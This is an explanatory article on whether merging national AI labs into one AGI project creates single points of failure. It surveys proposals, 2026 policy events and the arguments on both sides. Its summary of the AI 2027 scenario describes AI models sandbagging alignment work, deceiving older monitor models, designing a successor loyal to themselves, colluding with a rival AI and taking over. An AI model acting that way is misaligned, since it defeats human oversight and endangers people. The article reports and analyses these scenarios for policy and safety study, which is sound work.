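# Single points of failure in a consolidated national AGI project

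## What a consolidated national AGI project would be

A consolidated national AGI project is a proposed government-led effort that would absorb a country's leading AI laboratories and become the only organization there training frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Most discussion concerns the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each train frontier models. As of early December 2026, no such merger has happened.

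The proposal matters for AI safety because it would make one organisation responsible for building, securing and controlling models, work that several companies now do separately. Supporters expect this to leave fewer places where a disaster could start. Critics expect that any disaster that did start would cause the whole project to fail. Others think the internal design of a project matters more than the number of projects. Comparing these views requires some terms from AI and reliability engineering.

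### Terms

AGI refers to AI with a broad range of abilities, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI. A system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a chip design and plan a drug trial, each as well as a professional in the field, would come much closer.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. The weight store consists of the machines that hold the weights and the rules for accessing them.

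The training pipeline is everything that turns computing power into a finished model: the data, the code, the reward signals that score the model's outputs during training, and the tests developers run on it. A fault in the pipeline can affect every model it produces, just as a faulty torque wrench in a car plant can leave every car with loose bolts.

Developers usually build new models from older ones, train them on older models' outputs, or use older models to check them. A series of models connected in these ways is a model lineage. A flaw in one model can pass to the later models in its lineage.

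A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. For example, if a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. Similarly, some call-centre staff will hang up on difficult customers if they are paid by the number of calls they close.

In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, such as the only bridge to an island. Redundancy means having extra parts that can do the job if one fails; a twin-engine airliner, for example, can land on one engine. A common-cause failure happens when one event or flaw makes several supposedly separate parts fail at once. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia and lost all four engines within minutes, though the crew later restarted them and landed. Having four engines protects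 a plane well if a fan blade breaks in one of them, but it didn't help here because the ash entered all four together. Whether separate AI labs would protect a country against a dangerous model depends a good deal on whether a failure would be confined to one lab, like the broken blade, or would affect them all, like the ash.

### From several labs to one

A full merger would leave the United States with one model lineage, one training pipeline, one weight store and one chain of command, where it now has several of each.

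Each company now builds on its own earlier models. A merged project would have a single pool of chips and researchers, and the obvious way to use it is for one very large training run instead of several smaller ones. The project's models would then all descend from one model, probably the strongest any of the companies had at the time of the merger. The project would also have only one training pipeline, because a single run needs a common set of data, rewards and tests. The weights would be stored in one place, presumably under government guard.

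The chain of command determines who may start a training run, release a model or shut one down. Companies make these decisions now, but they no longer would after a merger. In March 2026, Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, was asked whether the company's government contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI if it built one. She said no, adding, "We control which models we deploy", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

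A government could consolidate some of the four without the others. It could make every lab keep its weights in the same guarded facility but leave the training runs separate, or it could put two rival teams, each with its own pipeline, under one command. "Full merger" here means consolidating all four.

### Where the idea comes from

The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, had made the comparison by August 2023 in a Politico essay, which Portside reprinted as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He wanted the government to take control of the most advanced models through a new "Humane AI Commission", and said that leaving them to the market would be like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. A gentler plan from the same year, the Foundation for American Innovation's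 *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, would have preserved the companies. It would have cleared participating firms to work on the "Red" tier of research and required all AI companies under US jurisdiction to follow disclosure rules.

While chairing the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wondered aloud at a conference in Washington whether national security called for merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon. He said the country had not had "three Manhattan Projects" but one.

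The fullest account of such a project is a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He guessed that the project would be a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the government, rather than soldiers taking over the labs' offices. The government might work with the companies through defence contracts, much as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs could therefore merge in the sense that matters here while staying legally private.

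Aschenbrenner argued that the government would have to step in because no private company could protect its weights from a determined Chinese espionage effort, and no chief executive should control what might be the most powerful weapon in existence. He also argued that competing labs would find it hard to slow down together when safety required it, whereas a single project could give up part of its lead to be more cautious. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, and he called his main claim descriptive, meaning that the project was coming whether or not anyone liked it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to him, disputes the comparison to the Manhattan Project. It argues that if AGI turns out to be an input to thousands of different products, as most militarily useful technologies are, a government can keep its own secrets without controlling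 the whole industry that supplies the input.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Tegmark (2024) quoted this wording and condemned the proposal as "a suicide race". The Commission defined AGI as systems that would match people in every cognitive domain and also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

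Despite the name, the Commission's recommendation fell short of a merger, and several labs could keep competing under it. eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* lists its specific requests as multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch, money for leading AI companies, and a "DX" rating for AI projects, the top grade in the system that decides whose orders defence suppliers fill first. Axios (2025) asked about the programme's structure and was told that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch", and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had themselves run on contracts with industry.

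Matt Chessen, a fellow at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, once the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, took the Manhattan comparison more literally than the Commission had and objected to it. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argued that secret and centralised development would concentrate power and lose the public's trust. They preferred an open, civilian-led programme on the Apollo model, which would pay for technical approaches that the companies neglect. Such a project would add variety, so a national AGI project does not have to mean a single line of models, although much of the debate treats the two as the same.

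### Merger, ownership, contracts and regulation

The term "nationalisation" adds to the confusion because it describes who owns a company, not how many independent efforts there are. A government could buy every leading lab and run them as rivals, or own none of them and still end up with one model through a joint venture like Aschenbrenner's. The table sorts the main arrangements by what they would leave in place.

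| Arrangement | Lineages and pipelines | Weight stores | Chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | One | One | One |
| Public ownership of labs that stay apart | Several | Several | One owner above several managements |
| Minority government stakes | Several | Several | Several, with the government as a shareholder |
| Government contracts | Several | Several, perhaps with copies on government systems | Several, with the government as a customer |
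| Regulation and testing | Several | Several | Several, with an agency that may be able to delay or block a release |

Only the arrangement in the top row replaces several of everything with one, but those in the lower rows can also create a shared weakness. For example, if a single agency clears every company's models with the same tests, any gap in those tests affects all the companies.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, ranks such measures by how much control they give the government. The lowest level is visibility, through reporting and model evaluations. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over certain training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development and secure facilities for selected models. The highest is outright takeover, a last resort if the other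 measures fail or a crisis strikes. The essay places the United States at the lower levels, "not close to formal nationalization", and predicts something like the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, antitrust, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

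### How things stood in December 2026

The American government intervened heavily in the AI industry during 2026 but did not merge any labs. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The dispute tests whether a lab can refuse the state, which is a question of command. The main legal point is that the government turned to a law on production, since no statute provides for merging AI labs.

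Executive Order 14409 followed in June. It set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to new frontier models for 30 days before release, and according to The Cairo Review it rejected any licensing regime. But the government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards, although it had no settled procedure for deciding such cases. By August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, were demanding an explanation of the standards in use. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, called the oversight unpredictable.

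Warner's own position had become milder. The framework he introduced in July would require government testing of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), but would leave the labs separate. Even this approach has met resistance. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that by 1 October a Republican objection had blocked one of his AI safety bills in the Senate.

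Some writers also discussed government ownership. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) described possible federal shareholdings, and the government's existing stake in the chipmaker Intel offers a precedent. Calls for full nationalisation increased over the following months. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) made a similar case for those two companies. At the end of October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. These arguments concern who owns the labs, and a government could accept all of them while keeping the labs separate.

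Opponents reject the premise of a national project. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes demands for central management as a response to every major technological revolution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has taken a position in between, saying in March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, notes that Altman may not think this likely.

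The body with the most suggestive name, the Super Intelligence Force, trains no models. President Trump announced it in early October under four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no statutory authority or budget, and that its task was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, from religious organisations to operators of critical infrastructure. A one-page safety accord that preceded it carried no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign.

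The closest thing to a national AI project today is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025. The executive order that launched it compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission links national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research, but does not absorb the companies that train frontier models. The administration requested $1.2 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion in today's economy, or some eighty times the Genesis request.

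Half of Aschenbrenner's forecast has therefore come true so far. The national security agencies became involved roughly when he expected. The merger has not happened, but his window runs to 2028. China is no closer to a merger. Beijing could compel its labs more easily than Washington could, but The Cairo Review argues that it has less need to, because it already steers them through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of computing power. The review also argues that a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers Beijing depends on.

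The same essay lists what might push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Three of the four would come as shocks, so the people who design any merger may have very little time.

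## The case that one project makes a single failure decisive

A hasty merger would be hard to reverse, and its opponents argue that it would also make any later mistake much harder to survive. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out most of this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compare a world with several Western AGI projects, which in practice means American ones, with a world that has only one. They define "one project" as a single organisation doing all the pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model.

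### Fewer outsiders who can find a fault

Finding a dangerous flaw in a frontier model takes people who know how such models behave, plenty of computing power and a reason to look. Rival labs have all three. If Google's researchers could show that an OpenAI model deceives its users, Google might win customers by publishing the result. If the two labs merged, publishing it would embarrass the researchers' own employer.

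Forethought describes the loss as "fewer actors with the technical expertise and incentives to expose malpractice". An outsider needs both. University scientists may want to expose a fault, but they can't train a model of similar size to test their suspicions. A contractor with the right skills may keep quiet in the hope of another contract. The same shortage of capable outsiders would make it easier for someone inside the project to give its models a secret loyalty.

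Competition can also make labs more careful, which Hadshar and Davidson call a race to the top. Labs scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. They may also build safer products if customers want safety and can recognise it. But in 2025 a critic told Davidson that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson accepted the point but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better.

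### No other system to oppose a bad one

If nobody finds the fault, a lab may end up with a powerful misaligned model. Hadshar worries more about such a model if it has no equals than if it exists alongside powerful aligned systems, even if several of the others are misaligned too. If a misaligned model were breaking into data centres, for example, the defenders would want a model of similar ability on their side. A consolidated project would have only its own models, which might share the flaw.

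Davidson went further, arguing that one responsible lab could improve the prospects of all the others. It might find and share a way to align much more capable models, or show by experiment that standard training produces models that seek power. He thought the second result would push every developer and regulator to take the problem more seriously. He also thought the world would be meaningfully less likely to get such evidence if four of the five leading labs closed and the survivor were picked at random.

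Davidson also compared two worlds. In the first, there are five projects, two of which have solved alignment. In the second, there is one project, with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The average success rate is the same in both, but he predicted that a proper analysis would find better odds of avoiding an AI takeover in the first. With one project, there is a 60 percent chance that no aligned system exists. With five, two projects can certainly build one, but three cannot.

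The comparison favours five projects only if two aligned labs can restrain the other three or share their knowledge with them. It also assumes that exactly two will succeed. If all five labs use similar methods, they may all succeed or all fail, in which case having five adds little protection.

Opponents answer that each extra project adds another chance of building a disastrous AI, and that one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Davidson compared this to the saying that one bad apple may spoil the bunch, and replied that one good apple may save it. He thought the good AIs would win by a large margin at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but he accepted that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. This is a large concession, because a national AGI project would aim for roughly that level of capability.

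By 2025 Davidson had also become more worried about labs racing each other. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. His argument therefore supports keeping at least one rival, but gives much less support to having many projects.

### Checks that rest on policy

Supporters of a merger can reply that a well-designed project would have its own safeguards, and Forethought suggests several. The project could let many companies fine-tune its models (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell access to them. The law could limit the project's ties to the rest of the government, require it to be open about its capabilities and risks, and bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies.

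Hadshar and Davidson object that these safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to its rivals, whoever is in office. A rule requiring the project to share its models lasts only until someone with the power to change it decides to. They say they have seen no plan that comes close to solving this problem, and ask what would stop a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

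Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to become more entangled with the government than any one of several would, because there is only one president and a government has limited attention. Officials who oversee the project and come to depend on its models for intelligence or defence might then be slow to find fault with them.

Competition depends on policy too. A government that can drop a safety rule can also merge the labs, which is the proposal at issue. But a merger would be conspicuous, and shareholders, courts and Congress could object, whereas a project could let an internal rule lapse without any outsider noticing.

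Owen Cotton-Barratt, who commented on drafts of the Forethought analysis, gives a more general reason such safeguards might fail. He compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts those who use it. In his view, people behave well partly because they live among, and depend on, others of roughly equal power. Leaders of a project that could overpower everyone else would not face that pressure, and the project would attract people who wanted to control it. It could therefore lose its conscientious leaders and sensible rules even if it started with both.

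Cotton-Barratt thinks several projects would ease much of this worry, although a few projects might collude. He is wary even of letting one project train the models and license them to many companies, since a single body would still decide whether the licences continued. But he wrote his essay as a deliberately one-sided warning, and he accepts that a single project may be the best option because separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

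### How confident Hadshar and Davidson are

Forethought presents its analysis as a rough research note and considers it "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They fear a coup leading to permanent dictatorship, and they expect the rest of the world to have less access to advanced AI and so less influence over its own future.

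They claim much less about misaligned AI. Their best guess is that a merger wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could curb the worst racing between American labs anyway. The case against a merger is therefore strongest for the risk that a person or small group abuses the project. For the risk of a misaligned model, the case relies heavily on the claims about aligned peers, and Davidson's comparison is a prediction of what an analysis he had not done would show.

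The likelihood of misalignment also matters. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from it below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many people in the field give. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept everything they say about concentrated power and still want a merger, if a single project would be more careful. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that the risk of an AI takeover might outweigh that of concentrated power, and that they haven't modelled the trade-off.

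They list other ways they could be wrong. A single project might be the only way to keep the weights safe, or regulation might not slow the labs down. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger, in which case the American lead would grow and leave more time for caution. They also point out that both arrangements depend on the government doing a good job, and a government too disorganised to run one project safely may also be too disorganised to regulate five.

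### A fictional example

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast in story form that shows how one flaw might spread through an entire project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses each of its models to help build and check the next.

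| Model | Help in building it | Who or what checks it | How it turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | Agent-1 | The company's safety team | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | Thousands of copies of Agent-2 | Researchers, with Agent-2 as a monitor | Dishonest where nobody can check, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | Agent-3, from which it starts as a copy | Agent-3 and other copies of Agent-4 | Working against the company |
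| Agent-5 | Agent-4, which designs it | Agents 2, 3 and 4 | Loyal to Agent-4 |

The checks fail mainly because the older models can't keep up with the newer ones. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of questions the training process can't tell honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-4 becomes very good at producing work that looks right to Agent-3. By September 2027, Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity.

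Agent-3 eventually finds some evidence. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment research, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain. The committee must then decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4.

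In the first ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect its own interests, and by mid-2030 the AIs have taken over and killed almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory stories, and get enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The first ending would have turned into this one if two of the ten committee members had voted differently.

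### Where the story cuts the other way

In *AI 2027*, the United States has not merged its labs when the committee votes. The government draws the companies into "a defense-contractor-like relationship", according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary. Several other American labs are still training models, but they don't prevent the disaster. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 to itself, so competitors can't test it, and their own models are months behind. The public learns of the problem from someone inside the company. Having several labs adds little redundancy in this story because one is so far ahead.

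The merger happens in the better ending. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can notice if it is plotting. Safer-1 is less capable than Agent-4, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20 rather than 70. To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the five trailing companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, giving it five times as much as DeepCent, its Chinese rival.

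Hundreds of alignment researchers then join the project and help produce an aligned model by January 2028. *AI 2027* attributes part of this success to a wider range of schools of thought and less groupthink. This complicates the case against a merger, because in the story consolidation makes up for some of the time lost to caution and brings a greater variety of people into the project, even though it leaves the country with one line of models.

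The timing of the merger helps, though, because it comes after OpenBrain has shut Agent-4 down. In August, before Agent-4 appeared, the White House had drawn up a plan to transfer the computing power. If the president had acted then, the extra chips would have gone towards building and running Agent-4. Even in this better ending, the danger of a single mistake remains. By April 2028, AIs have written most of the safety tests for Safer-4, a superintelligent successor, and the alignment team knows that if the model is misaligned, they will find out too late.

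China also merges its labs. The merger makes DeepCent more secure but leaves it with a single point of failure, so it adds internal checks and failsafes, which slow its work.

*AI 2027* also complicates Hadshar's argument about peers. In the first ending, China's DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, but it is misaligned too, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humanity. In the second ending, Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats pass on the warning, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. So in the story, another powerful AI is useful only if it is aligned and the people who need its warnings believe them.

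A story can't establish how likely any of this is. Kokotajlo and his colleagues first wrote the disastrous ending, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the second ending by asking how people would most likely stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

### What the scenario's writers recommend now

The later corrections to *AI 2027* mostly concern its dates. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median forecast for an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer by a year and a half. In November it added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI at publication, but that its median estimates had been somewhat later. In December it replaced a graph because it had generated the original curve incorrectly.

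The AI Futures Project's policy advice is quite different from either ending of *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the plan involves a verified deal between the two countries and a decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. They describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power", so even the ending with the merger was one to avoid.

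According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the new plan, Plan A, calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to develop superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check their work. This is close to what Hadshar and Davidson want to preserve, where power is spread out and capable outsiders look for faults. But an international agreement would restrain the companies in Plan A, and no such agreement restrains the labs that a merger would replace today.

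## The case that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster

Without an international agreement, each lab decides whether to build the next, more dangerous model. Supporters of a merger see this as the main problem with having several labs. If any one lab could cause a catastrophe, a country with five labs avoids one only if all five are careful or lucky. A comment on Forethought's post about centralisation sets out this argument in detail.

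### Drawing balls from an urn

The commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned AIs. The proportions depend partly on how good alignment research is, and the commenter doesn't try to estimate them. The image comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which each new technology is a ball drawn from an urn and a single black ball could destroy civilisation.

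On this view, each project carries a separate risk of producing a misaligned AGI, so more projects mean more chances of one. The commenter also holds that a misaligned AGI does more harm than an aligned one does good, because attack is easier than defence. One misaligned AGI may then be enough for a catastrophe, even if other labs' AGIs are aligned. Anyone who accepts these claims should want as few projects as possible. The commenter gives the example of a 5 percent risk of misalignment per project. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one misaligned AGI would be about 23 percent. Similar reasoning applies to theft, since each lab gives thieves another target.

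The commenter also wants to improve the urn between draws. A controlled programme would inspect each new AI carefully and use the aligned ones for alignment research, which would raise the share of good balls. It would draw again only when people were confident of the result. Five labs that each build an AGI in the same year all draw from the urn as it is that year, whereas a project that waited could make its second draw from a better urn.

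A merger doesn't guarantee patience. The risk depends on how many dangerous models people build, and one project can build many. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, trained a series of them with little pause. And if the labs tend to succeed or fail together because they use similar methods, extra labs add less risk than they would if their outcomes were independent.

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She doubted that adding projects is harmful overall, at least when going from one to two or three. She is probably right if an aligned AI can hold off a misaligned one, so the disagreement is about how hard that would be.

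### Why attack might beat defence

The commenter on Forethought's post claims that if two groups had similar resources, and one set out to destroy humanity while the other tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. One reason given is that humans "are flesh bags that die easily and never come back to life", unlike AIs. Another is that people care intensely about their own lives and their families', so a misaligned AI might gain control by threatening a small number of people rather than killing everyone. The commenter accepts that killing all of humanity with current technology would be pretty hard, but thinks extortion would be enough.

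The comment also cites human violence as evidence. Assassins have killed about 8 percent of US presidents in office. Most terrorist attacks kill few people but a handful kill a great many, and the commenter infers that more capable attackers would do far more damage. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favour the attacker by more than 1 to 1, though perhaps not by as much as 1,000 to 1.

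The dispute behind these examples is about the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with aligned AIs and similar resources could copy any plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence. The commenter thinks this is false, since a plan such as releasing a pathogen is of no use to someone who wants everyone to live.

As the commenter says, most of this argument is only intuition. The record of presidential assassinations is weak evidence about a contest between AIs over the whole human species, because a president is one person whom an attacker can reach in a crowd.

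### What a few months' head start would buy

Suppose a careful lab builds an aligned AGI and a rival builds a misaligned one three months later. The commenter doubts that the head start would help much. If attack is easier than defence, the careful lab needs a large advantage in resources or preparation, and three months is a short time to gain one. The commenter names some defences that would work, such as destroying advanced computing infrastructure, controlling who may use it, or banning advanced AI by global treaty. But all of them restrict who can build AI, and a private lab has no authority to impose them.

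The commenter only partly shared Davidson's hope that one responsible lab could help all the others. The commenter estimated that a shared alignment solution, if it happened, would have a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. The estimates were 30 percent for strong evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking models and 20 percent for safety practices that other companies could afford to copy. To share an alignment solution, a company would have to give valuable intellectual property to its competitors, and the commenter had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. Evidence of danger might persuade the other leading developers, but that could gain only one to three years before open-source projects and others caught up. After Davidson's reply, the commenter became somewhat more hopeful about the evidence.

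They also disagreed about whether customers would favor a lab that could prove its AI was aligned. Davidson suggested that such a lab would gain an economic advantage. The commenter guessed that fewer than 500 people, perhaps none, could check such a proof, and expected buyers to respond about as weakly as they do to a company's environmental and social record. Davidson answered that buyers gain nothing personally from a company's good record, but would gain from an AI that was really on their side. He added that buyers could trust a regulator or a government safety institute to check the proof.

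Regulation is a more general reply to the urn argument, because a government could limit the number of draws without merging projects. The commenter expects most regulation to go badly. Rules strict enough to work would have one authority deciding who can train which models, when and how, and the commenter would call that centralisation. Davidson uses that word only for a single project. Forethought itself suggests that labs might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI.

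The urn argument supports central control over dangerous training runs, and a merger is only one way to get it. A licensing body could also reduce the number of draws, while leaving the country with several model lineages, training pipelines and weight stores. Someone could accept every premise and still oppose a merger if they thought the government could make licensing work. However, the American government rejected a licensing regime in its executive order of June 2026, so this alternative does not exist yet.

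### The unilateralist's curse

Labs may also disagree about how dangerous a particular step is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this can lead even well-meaning people to do too many harmful things. When any member of a group can act alone, the least worried member decides for everyone. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier who believed a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

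In the mathematical version, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so that nobody should act, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will then go ahead by mistake about 16 percent of the time. If *p* is that chance and *N* actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This comes to 29 percent for two actors, about 50 percent for four and 58 percent for five. The chance rises even though no individual actor is more reckless, because the action goes ahead if the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of five estimates usually overstates the value by more than the highest of two.

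Now suppose five labs are each deciding whether to start a training run that is in fact too dangerous. If they merged and one director decided, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58 to 16 percent. If the heads of the five labs instead held a binding majority vote, it would fall to about 3 percent, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. Pooling judgements therefore helps more than merging does, and a merged project would lose much of that benefit if its director ignored dissent.

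Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone reduce their likelihood of doing so by just enough to cancel the bias. They might share their evidence and reasoning first, and might also set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the mathematical model, each of two actors should go ahead only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. Labs could follow such a rule without merging, but they would need to know roughly how many others faced the same choice. Sharing the evidence could also be dangerous if it helped someone build the AI model.

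The model assumes that actors care only about the common good. A company that expects to profit from an AI system has a reason to set a lower bar for releasing it, which makes the danger greater than the model predicts. The model also assumes that actors' errors are independent. Labs that read the same research and run similar tests will often make the same misjudgement, so having five of them adds less to the danger than the model predicts.

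The unilateralist's curse can also prevent a group from stopping. If a voluntary pause needs every lab's consent, the least worried lab can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the similar example of a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. Their model allows for this, because when an action is good, the freedom to act alone helps. Someone will almost always see the action's value even if others are too cautious. The curse is a reason to restrict labs only from actions that are probably harmful, and people who disagree about AGI often disagree about which actions those are.

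The urn argument doesn't depend on such disagreement. Suppose all five labs correctly believe that a training run carries a 5 percent risk, and all think the risk is worth taking. Nobody has misjudged anything, so there is no curse, but the country still runs the risk five times. The commenter drew the same distinction. Better discussion among the labs would reduce the curse, but the urn problem would remain until they trained fewer dangerous models.

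### How a race could reduce caution

The argument so far assumes that each lab is as careful when it has competitors as it would be alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might make every lab less careful.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

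Each team then picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose. In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety level.

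The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value of *μ*, complete safety sets a team back by as much as the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

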